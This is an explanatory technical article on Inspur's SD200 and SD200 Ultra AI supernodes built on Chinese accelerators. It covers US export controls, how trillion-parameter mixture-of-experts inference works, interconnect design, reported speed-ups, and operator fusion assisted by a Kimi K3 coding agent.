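# Inspur's Yuannao SD200: a supernode for running trillion-parameter models on Chinese chips

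## Why trillion-parameter models need many linked chips

The Yuannao SD200 is an AI server that links 64 Chinese-made accelerators (chips built for AI calculation, such as GPUs) so they can jointly run one very large language model. Inspur Information, China's largest server maker, announced it in August 2025. Yuannao is the company's server brand, which English-language reports often translate as Metabrain, as DigiTimes did on 14 August 2025. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest Chinese models have about a trillion of them.

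*China's AI compute* (Tao, 2026) defines a supernode as a system whose separate computing nodes share one memory address space and work logically as a single computer. Nvidia's NVL72 rack popularised the design. Inspur built its own because very large models need many linked chips and because US policy denies the company American chips.

### Inspur Information and the export controls

Inspur Information is the listed server subsidiary of Inspur Group and does business abroad as IEIT Systems. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 27)* (2025) reported revenue of 80.2 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, up 90% from a year earlier, and net profit of 799 million yuan, about 1% of revenue. The research firms Gartner and IDC ranked the company second in the world and first in China for servers in the first quarter of 2025.

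Much of that business developed around American technology. Data Center Dynamics' *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur* described joint ventures with IBM and Cisco in China and sales to large cloud companies worldwide. Nvidia and AMD sold chips to Inspur's units, and in March 2023 both were urgently trying to determine whether they had to stop, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

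The cause was the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added Inspur Group from 2 March 2023, for acquiring and trying to acquire US-origin goods in support of China's military modernisation. Exporters then needed a licence to supply Inspur Group with any item covered by US export rules, and officials would refuse applications by default. The restrictions also covered some goods made outside the United States.

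The 2023 listing named only the parent company, so Nvidia and AMD had to work out how it applied. The US government settled the matter two years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added six Inspur subsidiaries from 25 March 2025, citing their part in developing supercomputers for military use. One is Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co., Ltd., whose listed aliases include "Inspur Information" and "IEIT Systems". Its license applications face a policy of denial, which is stricter than the presumption of denial that applies to the parent. According to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, the six included units that had been used to get around the 2023 listing.

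The SD200 appeared less than five months after the 2025 listing. That is probably too little time to design such a machine from scratch, so the listing is unlikely to be why Inspur started the project. But it made a version with Nvidia chips much harder to build.

US export rules have been looser for other Chinese companies, at least formally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on 15 January 2026. The change applies to chips with a total processing performance, a score for calculating speed, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sales to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. Exporters must also certify that controls on particular end users do not prohibit the sale,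 so the change did not undo Inspur's listing.

China then restricted imports of the chips that the US had approved for export. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August 2026 China was licensing H200 imports case by case and requiring each buyer to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China.

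Renting chips abroad has also become harder. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 570 chips at the January ceiling would reach that threshold.

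All this pushes Chinese buyers towards domestic accelerators, which are generally weaker individually. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) describes supernodes as one way for Chinese suppliers to make up for limited access to advanced chip manufacturing, by connecting more chips where a single one isn't powerful enough. How well this works depends on a large model's hardware requirements.

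### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, fragments of text about as long as a short word. Running a trained model is called inference, and it has two stages. In the first, prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for every token in every layer, which later tokens will need. Prefill keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy because many tokens pass through the same weights together.

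In the next stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the chips must fetch weights from memory again, and they do only a little arithmetic per byte. The speed of decode therefore usually depends more on how fast the chips can read memory than on how fast they can calculate.

Most of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and each token uses only a few. Take an illustrative model with one trillion parameters and 60 layers. Every layer has 384 experts and uses eight of them for any one token, so that about 32 billion parameters are active per token. During decode, each layer goes as follows:

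1. The chip handling the token consults the working record of the conversation, a step called attention.
2. A small network, the router, scores the 384 experts and picks eight.
3. The chip sends the token, in the form of a list of several thousand numbers, to whichever chips hold those eight experts.
4. The experts do their calculations and return the results. The first chip combines them and moves on to the next layer.

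When many conversations are in progress, every chip sends tokens to every other chip at the same time, a pattern called all-to-all communication. This happens twice in each layer, once to send tokens out and once to return the results, so generating a single token of the answer takes 120 exchanges. Each exchange must wait for the calculation before it to finish.

### Fitting the model into memory

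A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. One trillion parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each take up 1 terabyte (TB). At 4 bits they take up 0.5 TB, usually with some loss of accuracy. All the experts must be in memory even though each token uses only eight per layer, because the next token may need different ones.

Each conversation needs additional memory. If a model with 60 layers stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token, it needs about 0.12 megabytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 12 gigabytes (GB). Model designers can compress this data considerably, but it still grows with every user and every page of text.

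An ordinary AI server holds eight accelerators. If each has 64 GB of memory, the server has 512 GB, about half of what the 8-bit model needs. The 4-bit version fits and leaves 12 GB, enough for one long conversation. Sixty-four such accelerators have about 4.1 TB, enough for the 8-bit weights and roughly 250 long conversations.

This argument is weaker for chips with more memory. Eight accelerators with 192 GB each hold 1.5 TB in total, enough for the weights and a fair number of users, so capacity alone does not require 64 chips. Speed is a stronger reason to link that many.

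### The bandwidth floor

However fast a chip calculates, it cannot produce a token before it has read the weights that the token needs. For a single conversation this sets a lower limit on decode time:

minimum time per token = bytes of active weights ÷ combined memory bandwidth

The illustrative model has 32 GB of active weights at 8 bits. Eight accelerators that each read 1 TB per second need at least 4 milliseconds to read those weights, while 64 need at least 0.5 milliseconds. The 64 accelerators have the combined bandwidth of about ten chips at the ceiling in the January 2026 US rule, so many weaker chips can in principle substitute for fewer stronger ones.

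In practice nobody reaches the floor, because it leaves out communication and the gaps between programs. If each of the 120 exchanges takes 20 microseconds, communication adds 2.4 milliseconds. A chip also runs each layer as a series of small programs and sits idle briefly between them. If each layer has ten programs and the chip loses 4 microseconds at each, the gaps add another 2.4 milliseconds. On these assumed figures, the overheads total nearly ten times the floor, and adding more chips would hardly help.

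Much therefore depends on software and engineering. Zhou and She cite a computing platform that iFlytek and Huawei launched on Chinese hardware in 2023. In training, it began at about 30% of the efficiency of a similar-sized Nvidia cluster. Changes to its programs and to how it divided the job raised that to between 84% and 93%.

### Splitting a model across chips

The floor also assumes that all the chips read at the same time and that each reads an equal share. How close a machine comes to this depends on how its operators divide the model among the chips.

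Tensor parallelism splits each table of weights across the chips. Each chip multiplies the token by its own slice, and the chips then add up their partial results, typically twice per layer. Every chip works on every token, which speeds up a single answer. But all the chips must wait for the slowest one at each addition, and with 64 chips each slice is small.

Expert parallelism places whole experts on different chips. In the example, each chip would hold six of the 384 experts in every layer, and only the tokens would move between chips. A single conversation uses only eight experts per layer at a time, on at most eight chips, so at least 56 chips have no expert work in that layer. Hundreds of simultaneous conversations spread the load more evenly, but a chip with a popular expert can still delay the rest. Operators often combine the two methods, for instance by slicing the attention part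 of each layer across chips and distributing the experts whole.

Both need a fast network. Inside an eight-card server, short, very fast links called the scale-up network connect the accelerators. The slower scale-out network connects the servers to each other. Suppose a 64-chip system is built from eight ordinary servers, with the experts spread evenly across them. For any given token, seven out of eight experts are then in a different server, so nearly every exchange has to cross the slower network. If each exchange takes 100 microseconds instead of 20, communication alone takes 12 milliseconds per token.

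Adding capacity to the outside network would not necessarily fix this, because with few users the fixed delay of each message matters more than the volume of data. A token's list of 7,000 numbers takes up only 7 kilobytes at 8 bits each. Peng Li, chief technology officer of the Chinese chip designer MetaX, told Zhou and She that chips communicate more often and in smaller pieces during inference than during training, which makes fast links especially important.

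Several servers can also divide the model by layer, with the first layers on one server, the next layers on another, and so on. A token then crosses the slow network only a handful of times. This pipeline solves the memory problem and can serve many users well, but it does little to speed up a single answer, because only one server's memory is working on a given token at any moment. The minimum time per token is still 4 milliseconds, the same as with eight chips.

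A supernode extends the scale-up network to all its accelerators, so that exchanges between experts stay on the fast links. Most supernodes now deployed in China have fewer than 100 accelerators, Zhou and She report. Peng considered 64 enough for many current models and thought larger supernodes risked unnecessary cost. Peng has an interest in that answer because MetaX sells a 64-card cabinet, but the memory calculation above also supports it.

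### Latency and throughput

Two measures describe how fast such a machine runs. Time per output token is the average delay between successive tokens of one answer. Dividing 1,000 by that delay in milliseconds gives the tokens per second that one user sees. Throughput is the number of tokens the machine produces per second for all its users combined.

Operators raise throughput by batching, or decoding one token for many users in the same step. The table applies batching to the illustrative model on 64 accelerators that each read 1 TB per second. It includes a fixed 5 milliseconds per step for communication and gaps, and assumes the router spreads tokens randomly and the chips share the reading evenly.

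| Users at once | Weights read per step | Time per output token | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 GB | 5.5 ms | 182 | 182 |
| 64 | 743 GB | 16.6 ms | 60 | 3,850 |
| 256 | 995 GB | 20.6 ms | 49 | 12,500 |

Going from one user to 256 makes each answer take almost four times as long but raises the machine's total output nearly seventyfold. Most of the slowdown comes early, because the model routes each user's token to its own set of eight experts, and the chips soon have to read almost the whole model at every step. After that, additional users share the same reads and add little delay.

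Real machines are slower than this when they serve many conversations at once, because exchanges take longer when they carry more tokens and the chips must read the working records as well as the weights. For 250 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, reading those records would add about 48 milliseconds to every step, more than everything else in the table combined.

The measure that matters depends on the buyer. A Lenovo representative told Zhou and She that Chinese customers were looking more closely at how many tokens a system generates per second and the cost of each, which favours large batches. Tao sees growing demand for quick responses from AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps and often cannot begin one step until the previous one has finished. A machine tuned for a single fast answer may suit them despite its poor throughput.

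## The 64-chip SD200 of August 2025

Inspur launched the SD200 on 7 August 2025 at an open-computing conference in Beijing. A week later, DIGITIMES's *News tagged AI inference* (2025) carried the headline that the machine "takes on trillion-parameter AI with four top Chinese models". The specifications appear in *超节点* (蒋, 2026), a survey of supernodes for the brokerage Kaiyuan Securities. 蒋 took the specifications from Inspur's own Yuannao account, and counts Inspur among the companies that stand to gain from supernodes.

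The machine joins 64 accelerators in one scale-up network. Together they have up to 4 TB of memory, or 64 GB each. The host processors are general-purpose chips that run the operating system and send work to the accelerators. They have up to 64 TB of ordinary memory of their own.

According to 蒋, the design also makes the accelerators' shared address space eight times larger. The comparison is probably with an ordinary eight-card server, since the SD200 has eight times as many cards. If so, the SD200 is in effect eight servers, each with its own hosts, and Inspur had to make their accelerators work as if they were in a single server.

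### Eight servers, one set of addresses

A chip reads or writes a location in memory by issuing its address, a number that identifies the location. In an ordinary server, the host assigns addresses to its own eight accelerators when it starts up. Accelerators in other servers have no addresses on this host, because different hosts run them under separate operating systems. A program that needs their data has to receive it as a message over the network. Software on the sending server copies the data into a buffer and passes it to a network card, and software on the receiving server unpacks it.

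Inspur avoids this with "remote GPU virtual mapping". 蒋 gives only the name and the result, but the name suggests a familiar technique in which each host reserves a range of addresses for accelerators it does not own. When a chip reads or writes an address in that range, the hardware forwards the request to the server that holds the memory. An accelerator in the first server can then read memory in the eighth with the same kind of instruction it uses locally.

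Some suppliers treat this as the test of a real supernode. Sun Yanan, a product specialist at the server brand KunTai, told 陶 (2026), in *神州鲲泰“双芯”矩阵发布，国产算力底座进入系统级竞争时代*, that a supernode differs essentially from an ordinary cluster because it can load from and store to remote memory without copying data. Sun dismissed machines joined only by Ethernet, the standard data-centre network, as stacked servers. This definition suits KunTai, which sells supernodes that use Huawei's rival to Ethernet, but it identifies a real technical difference. In *WAIC观察｜模型奔着5万亿参数去了，国产算力在“光电”之间抢跑* (郑, 2026), Dong Longfei of the chip designer Moore Threads compared 256 chips that can read each other's memory to 256 painters working on one canvas.

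Even with shared addresses, a chip reads another chip's memory more slowly than its own. By 蒋's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C reads its own memory at 3.2 TB per second, but its link to the scale-up network carries only 392 GB per second, about an eighth as much. 蒋 gives neither number for the SD200. Because some gap like this is normal, software still places the weights so that each chip reads mostly from its own memory and sends only the tokens across the network.

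### Switches, routes and groups

蒋 describes the network as "open bus switching". The bus is a connection that carries memory reads and writes directly, and the switches are chips that pass them from one accelerator to another. 蒋 does not name the switch chips or say how Inspur arranged the links between them.

The arrangement matters because experts on any card may need to exchange data with experts on any other card. Wiring each of 64 cards directly to all the rest would take 63 links per card and 2,016 in total. Google arranges its TPU chips in four-by-four-by-four blocks and links each chip only to its nearest neighbours. That takes six links per chip, but a message may need six hops, even with the ends of each row joined. Nvidia's NVL72 uses a single layer of switches, which puts every chip one switch away from every other but requires switches with enough capacity for all of them.

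*浪潮信息CXL降本25%+超节点突破 AI算力高增可期* (2026), a summary of an analyst's note on the financial news site 中财网, credits two more features, "64-card global routing" and dynamic switching between topologies, with greatly reducing delays. It gives no measurements and explains neither term. Global routing presumably means that one set of routes covers all 64 cards, so traffic between servers does not have to pass through a gateway. Switching topologies probably means regrouping the cards or changing the paths between them to suit the job.

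Regrouping would be useful because operators often run prefill and decode on separate accelerators, since a long prompt can otherwise delay the next token for other users. 蒋 reports that the SD200 uses an optimised version of this method. Huang Xiangjun of MetaX told 郑 that models of roughly 700 billion to one trillion parameters typically need about 16 cards for each stage. On that estimate, a 64-card machine could run two complete copies of such a model, or one copy with larger groups. When prefill ends, the working record of the conversation has to move from the prefill group to the decode group. For the 100,000-token conversation in the earlier example, that record is 12 GB, which the supernode's fast internal network can carry.

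中财网 also mentions "intelligent bus management" but doesn't explain it. Peng Li of MetaX told Zhou and She that managing any supernode involves monitoring each processor, finding communication failures, saving diagnostic information, restoring interrupted jobs and dividing up the work. This gets harder as the number of cards grows. Dong told 郑 that large supernodes can cost on the order of 100 million yuan and that one broken card may put the whole machine out of use. Dong was speaking of supernodes in general, and neither 蒋 nor 中财网 makes clear whether an SD200 can keep running with 63 cards.

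### One decode step

Suppose the SD200 runs the illustrative model from the previous section, with the experts spread evenly over its cards. If the machine works as its description suggests, one layer of decode uses the hardware like this:

1. The card that holds the conversation's working record carries out attention from its own memory. Once the router has picked the experts, the card looks up their addresses.
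2. The card writes the token's list of numbers straight into the memory of the cards that hold those experts. The switches forward each write according to its address, and the host processors do not handle the data.
3. Each receiving card reads its expert's weights from its own memory and writes the result back to the first card in the same way.

The hosts' main jobs are to accept requests, convert text to tokens and back, and start programs on the accelerators.

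The example's 120 exchanges per token are realistic for a large model. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 120 per token in Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *硅谷扔出“巨内核”，中国团队祭出“超级算子”，万亿参数模型效率战打响* (李, 2026).

蒋 gives no link delay for the SD200, but says data takes less than 400 nanoseconds to travel between two accelerators through a switch chip that the American company Broadcom released a month earlier. At that speed, 120 exchanges would spend about 0.05 milliseconds in transit, out of the 2.4 milliseconds allowed for them in the earlier example. Nearly all of the 2.4 milliseconds would be spent preparing the data, starting programs and waiting for the slowest card. A fast bus is necessary for quick answers, but most of the remaining gains have to come from software.

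### The speed-ups reported for 2025

For the full 64-card machine, 蒋 reports a "super-linear" improvement of 3.7 times on DeepSeek R1 and 1.7 times on Kimi K2. Both are open Chinese models; R1 has 671 billion parameters and K2 has about one trillion. Super-linear scaling means that doubling the number of chips more than doubles the output.

蒋 states no baseline for either figure. The survey also omits the number of users, the length of the prompts and the precision of the weights, and it gives no result in tokens per second. The figures could mean two quite different things:

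- **Output per card.** Each card in the full machine produces 3.7 times as much as a card in some smaller system. This fits the word "super-linear". Against an eight-card server, it would mean almost 30 times the total output.
- **Output of the whole machine.** The 64 cards together produce 3.7 times as much as the smaller system. That is super-linear only if the smaller system had at least 18 cards for DeepSeek R1 and at least 38 for Kimi K2.

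The models' memory requirements suggest which baselines Inspur may have used. At 8 bits, DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 GB, too much for eight 64 GB cards, so the smallest system of whole servers that could hold it has 16 cards. Kimi K2 would nearly fill the memory of 16 cards, so 32 is a more convenient size. From those baselines, linear scaling to 64 cards would multiply output by four for R1 and by two for Kimi K2. Total gains of 3.7 and 1.7 would then be 93% and 85% of linear, which is good for a machine of this kind but not super-linear. Nothing in 蒋 confirms that Inspur used these baselines, but the calculation shows that whether the scaling counts as super-linear depends on them.

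It is quite possible for throughput to grow faster than the number of cards. After loading DeepSeek R1, 16 cards have about 350 GB left for conversations, while 64 cards have about 3,400 GB. Four times as many chips thus have room for nearly ten times as many conversations, and larger batches produce more tokens per card. A baseline of two ordinary servers would also have to send many of its exchanges over the slower network between them. Both effects would favour the SD200 and are real advantages of a supernode. But separating prefill from decode may also account for part of the gain, and operators can do that on ordinary servers. Without the baseline, readers cannot tell how much the hardware contributed.

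The speed-ups also don't show how fast a single user receives an answer. Inspur's later results, such as the 4.77 milliseconds per token that 中财网 reported for Kimi K2.6 in July 2026, measure that delay.

### Room for four trillion parameters?

The SD200 can hold a single model with four trillion parameters, according to 中财网. At 8 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 4,000 GB. Sixty-four cards with 64 GB each have 4,096 GB, which leaves 1.5 GB per card. The software that runs the model would probably use most or all of that, leaving little or nothing for users' conversations. At 16 bits, the weights would need almost twice the memory available.

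At 4 bits, the weights take up about 2,000 GB and leave roughly the same amount of memory free, enough for about 170 conversations of 12 GB each. The claim is therefore believable for a 4-bit model, but not for a usable 8-bit one. 中财网 does not state the precision, but it lists memory quantisation, which means storing numbers in fewer bits, among Inspur's optimisations.

Inspur could also have moved to accelerators with more memory by the time 中财网 published its summary, almost a year after the launch, but the summary gives no memory size. The 64 TB attached to the hosts could hold a far larger model, but the accelerators would then have to keep fetching weights over a slower connection, which would defeat the purpose of the machine.

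No open model of that size existed to test the claim. The largest in September 2026 was Kimi K3, and 李 reports that its developer recommends servers with 64 cards or more. At 8 bits per weight, it would fill 2,800 GB of the SD200's memory and leave about 1,300 GB. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 would fit together with more than half the memory free. But the limit may matter soon. Ding Yunfan of the chip designer Biren told 郑 to expect models with five trillion parameters in 2027, which would fit on the SD200 as 蒋 describes it only at about 6 bits per weight or less.

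### Unnamed accelerators and an "open" design

Neither 蒋 nor 中财网 names the accelerators, though 中财网 calls them "local" GPUs and 蒋 presents the SD200 as a boost for domestic ones. They can't be Ascend 910Cs in the machine 蒋 describes, because each 910C has 128 GB of memory and 64 of them would have 8 TB, twice the stated maximum.

Kunlunxin, an AI chip company associated with Baidu, is the only supplier publicly tied to an Inspur supernode. Zhou and She report that Inspur worked with Kunlunxin to develop the supernode it showed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. They do not name the model, and it may not have been an SD200. Xinhua's *Domestic AI supernode products draw attention at World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2026) includes a photograph of a staff member at the event presenting the CRS6000S, another Inspur supernode. Launched in January 2026, the CRS6000S holds 32 or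 64 Chinese accelerators in a cabinet but joins only 32 in each scale-up network. The partnership is good evidence that Inspur builds supernodes around Kunlunxin's chips, but it only weakly suggests that the SD200 uses them.

Inspur has other potential suppliers. On 21 August 2026, Inspur Information was one of more than ten companies that signed strategic cooperation agreements with the chip company Zhongcheng Hualong at an event in Beijing, according to 凤凰网科技's *中诚华隆发布HL200推理芯片及万卡集群，国产AI算力迈入体系化新阶段* (2026). At the same event, Zhongcheng Hualong launched its HL200 inference chip, which supports 4-bit and 8-bit calculation. The article does not connect the chip with the SD200.

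Inspur probably calls the bus "open" because it works with chips from several makers. Nvidia's NVLink was largely closed to other companies' chips until May 2025, when Nvidia began to let some of them connect. Inspur does not make accelerators, so it has good reason to want a bus that is not tied to one supplier. "Open" doesn't necessarily mean that Inspur has published the design or that any chip will work in the machine without changes. 蒋 does not say which communication protocol the bus uses.

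As alternatives to NVLink, 蒋 describes the UALink consortium's standard, Broadcom's version of Ethernet for supernodes, and three Chinese protocols. China Mobile and 48 partners published the first version of one of these, OISA, in June 2024 and the second in August 2025, the month the SD200 launched. Huawei opened the specification of its UnifiedBus that September, and the chipmaker Hygon released its own protocol in December.

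By July 2026, chipmakers, internet companies and telecoms operators had yet to agree on a common standard for connecting GPUs, an Inspur representative told Zhou and She. Server makers therefore often have to mediate between their customers and several chip companies. Zhou and She add that even when a chip physically fits a server, applications and development tools may still need to be adapted to it. For the SD200, an open bus may save Inspur from designing a whole new machine for each accelerator, but much of the software still has to be adapted and tuned again.

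Inspur most likely builds each SD200 with a single make of accelerator and can offer different makes to different customers. Neither 蒋 nor 中财网 mentions a machine that mixes them. In a mixed machine, the faster cards would spend much of their time idle, because in every exchange the cards wait for the slowest. Each make would also need its own version of every program. Mixing would be least awkward with one make for prefill and another for decode, because those groups mainly need to hand over the working record, but both would still have to store it in a compatible form.

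"Domestic" describes only the accelerators. Neither 蒋 nor 中财网 gives the origin of the host processors, switch chips and memory. Chinese suppliers differ in how many of the parts they make themselves. Zhou and She report that ZTE's supernode uses the company's own processors, network cards and switch chips. Moore Threads makes the GPUs for its supernode but buys the host processors from another company, Dong told 郑. The origin of these parts matters for Inspur because the US restrictions cover more than AI chips. If the SD200's hosts use Intel or AMD processors, new supplies to Inspur Information need an American licence, and US policy is to refuse it.

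## The 2026 versions and their speed records

Inspur reported two speed records in 2026. The 64-card SD200 reached 4.77 milliseconds per token on Kimi K2.6. In September a 128-card version, the SD200 Ultra, reached 5.85 milliseconds on Kimi K3, a model almost three times as large.

### The 64-card machine on Kimi K2.6

At 4.77 milliseconds per token, one user receives about 210 tokens per second, or roughly a page of English text every three seconds. 中财网 also reports that the time to the first token fell by 35%, but doesn't give the starting figure. It also omits the number of users, the length of the prompts, the precision of the weights, and whether Inspur used speculative decoding, a way of guessing several tokens ahead.

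The 4.77-millisecond test probably had only one user or a handful. The illustrative model in the first section, which has about the same shape as the Kimi K2 family, needed 5.5 milliseconds per token on 64 cards for one user and 16.6 for 64 users. Those figures assume that the cards read memory at 1 TB per second, so the test could have had more users if Inspur's cards are much faster.

中财网 credits the result to work on communication algorithms, memory quantisation and just-in-time compilation, but gives no details.

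A communication algorithm sets the order in which cards pass data to each other. Suppose 64 cards have to add up their partial results. If they pass the data around a ring, this takes 126 short steps. Instead, each card can write its result to the other 63 at once, and then every card adds up all 64 results itself. This sends far more data but takes only one communication step, so it is faster when each message is a few kilobytes.

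Quantisation cuts the number of bytes the cards have to read. This saves a single user little time, since going from 8 bits to 4 would take about 0.25 milliseconds off the illustrative model's step. The larger benefit is that it frees memory for other conversations.

Just-in-time compilation translates a program into chip instructions while the job is running. A program compiled in advance has to handle any batch size and prompt length, but a just-in-time compiler can use the actual sizes to leave out unneeded checks, cut the data into blocks that fit the chip and combine neighbouring programs. The first run is slower, but later runs reuse the compiled code.

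This model has run faster elsewhere. *430+ tokens per second* (Kejzman, Hack and colleagues, 2026) reported 449 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 on the American cloud service Crusoe, with speculative decoding.

The CRS6000S has a smaller scale-up network of 32 cards and probably appeals to buyers because it costs less. Huang Xiangjun estimates that a model with up to a trillion parameters needs 16 cards for prefill and 16 for decode, so 32 cards can run one copy. A customer who doesn't need larger models or record speeds could buy half as many cards and a simpler network.

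### 128 cards in one machine

Inspur announced the SD200 Ultra on 21 September 2026 at AICC, an AI computing conference. The fullest accounts are 李's article and 网易's *AI自己榨干算力！让Kimi K3自己写「超级算子」，推理快了3倍* (2026). They appeared on the same day, and both compare slow trains with high-speed rail, a comparison 李 attributes to Liu Jun, Inspur's chief AI strategy officer. Both probably draw on the same company briefing, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

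The Ultra has 8 TB of accelerator memory. Each card has 64 GB, the same as in the 2025 machine, so Inspur doubled the capacity by doubling the number of cards. 网易 says the Ultra can run a model with ten trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 5 TB and fits comfortably, but at 8 bits it would need 10 TB, too much to fit.

李 calls the network a "3D Hyper Mesh" but doesn't explain the term. A hyper mesh usually links each card directly to all the others in its row along each of three dimensions, so a message needs at most three hops. Google's TPU blocks, by contrast, link each chip to its nearest neighbours. With 128 cards arranged four by four by eight, a hyper mesh needs 13 direct links per card, compared with 127 if every card were linked directly to every other.

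The size is close to the limit for copper wiring. Ding Yunfan of Biren told Zheng that copper cables inside supernodes can run only one to three metres, which allows at most 64 cards in one cabinet and 128 in two linked cabinets. Larger machines need optical links.

The delay between cards is as low as 0.69 microseconds, according to 李. Inspur also introduced "symmetric memory", which cut the time needed to add up partial results across cards by a factor of 3.5. The term normally means that every card reserves a block of memory with the same layout, so any card can calculate where to write on any other. 网易 explains that in older clusters a host processor had to arrange each transfer.

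Li describes this as the first direct connection between accelerator memories in a supernode built on Chinese chips. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 SD200, whose cards already shared a single address space. Perhaps the hosts in the 2025 version still had to set up many of the transfers.

### How Inspur fused the operators

An operator is one calculation in a model, such as a multiplication by a table of weights, and a kernel is the program that carries it out on the chip. In ordinary inference software, each kernel loads its data from accelerator memory, calculates, writes the result back and stops before the next one starts. 网易 reports that Kimi K3 needs thousands of kernel calls for each token. With few users, each calculation is tiny, so the pauses between kernels take up a larger share of the time. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes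 the same problem on an Nvidia chip, which spent "a surprising fraction" of each step waiting at small batch sizes.

Inspur merged the small operators in K3's attention and expert layers into large ones, which it calls super operators. 李 describes two stages:

1. **Keeping results on the chip.** Inspur cuts the data into blocks, or tiles, small enough for the chip's own registers and cache. One calculation leaves its result there and the next picks it up, which saves a trip to accelerator memory and back. It also saves starting a new kernel.
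2. **Overlapping the work.** While the chip calculates on one tile, it fetches the next and writes out the previous one. Data for other cards also leaves tile by tile, so much of the communication happens during the calculation instead of after it.

李 reports that this cut the number of operators to a tenth and made inference more than three times as fast. 李 gives no baseline, but the most likely one is the same machine with unfused operators. A rough calculation supports a gain of about this size. If a step has 3,000 kernels and loses 4 microseconds at each, the gaps take 12 milliseconds. With 300 kernels, they take 1.2 milliseconds. Saving 10.8 milliseconds would shorten a step from about 16.7 milliseconds to 5.85, making it 2.8 times as fast.

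Gains elsewhere have been smaller. *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) reported that a small model fused into a single kernel ran around 50% faster than leading inference software. Cohere's engine was 25% to 41% faster than vLLM, a widely used open inference program. LMSYS's *Optimizing Ling-2.6-1T on TPU with SGLang-JAX* (2026) is a closer parallel because it covers a trillion-parameter model. It reported that using one kernel to send tokens to the experts, run them and gather the results cut the time for an expert layer in prefill from 5.16 to 2.42 milliseconds. Spector and colleagues and Cohere compared their work with well-tuned software, whereas Inspur probably started from software that was much less optimised. An unnamed industry source told 李 that an unoptimised supernode may reach only about 10 tokens per second on K3.

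### Kimi K3 as its own programmer

Fusing operators by hand is slow because the programmer has to plan how every tile of data moves through a particular chip. Liu Jun said engineers had long known that running hundreds of separate operators was inefficient, but that fixing it by hand took an enormous amount of work. Inspur therefore built an agent around Kimi K3 that generates, checks and revises super operators for K3 itself.

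The job suits AI because it is easy to check whether an operator gives the right numbers and to measure whether it is faster. NetEase cites an April 2026 project in which Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, worked with Nvidia on 235 kernels. In three weeks, their agents made the kernels 38% faster on average. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, who writes kernels for DeepSeek, expected AI to match or beat Liu's own work within six months to a year.

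李 says the agent added a further 50% to the earlier performance. 网易's headline attributes the threefold gain to K3's own operators. 李's version is more specific and fits the Cursor project better. If the two gains multiply, the machine ran at about 38 tokens per second before any fusion. The almost fourfold increase from 10 would then have required other improvements, such as faster communication.

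### Where 5.85 milliseconds might go

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. Inspur has not named the cards, so their bandwidth is unknown. If each card can read 1 TB per second, 128 cards could read 52 GB in 0.41 milliseconds, about a fourteenth of the reported time.

In practice there is more to read for each token. According to the model data in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI, the model's developer, stored the 896 selectable experts in each layer at 4 bits but left the attention weights and the two shared experts unquantised. A token uses 16 selectable experts in each of 92 layers. These contain about 49 billion parameters and take up 26 GB with their scaling factors. The other 55 billion parameters the token uses take up about 111 GB at 16 bits, for a total of 137 GB. The same calculation for the whole model gives 1.56 TB,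 which matches the size of the released files reported by the cloud company Spheron.

The placement of the experts also affects speed. If each expert is stored whole on one card, that card takes about 17.5 microseconds to read it, while most of the other cards have no expert to run. Over 92 layers, these reads add up to 1.6 milliseconds, or more when two of the chosen experts share a card.

| Weights read in one step | Minimum time at 1 TB per second per card |
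|---|---|
| All active weights at 4 bits, shared evenly (52 GB) | 0.41 ms |
| Active weights as released, shared evenly (137 GB) | 1.07 ms |
| Active weights as released, experts kept whole (137 GB) | 2.5 ms |
| Every expert in use, shared evenly (about 1.5 TB) | 11.7 ms |

The last row applies when many users are active and their tokens together need almost every expert. The time in that row is twice the reported time, so unless the cards read at least 2 TB per second, Inspur must have set the record with few users.

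Reading weights thus takes roughly 0.4 to 2.5 milliseconds, leaving 3.4 to 5.4 for everything else. As in the earlier estimate for the 64-card machine, transit between cards takes up little of the remainder, about 0.08 milliseconds for 120 exchanges. The messages are also small. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that K3 compresses each token to 3,584 numbers before sending it, half as many as K2, which lets it use twice as many experts for the same traffic. If the 120 exchanges took up the whole remainder, each would last between 28 and 45 microseconds. Each exchange must actually take less, because the arithmetic and the gaps between kernels use some of this time.

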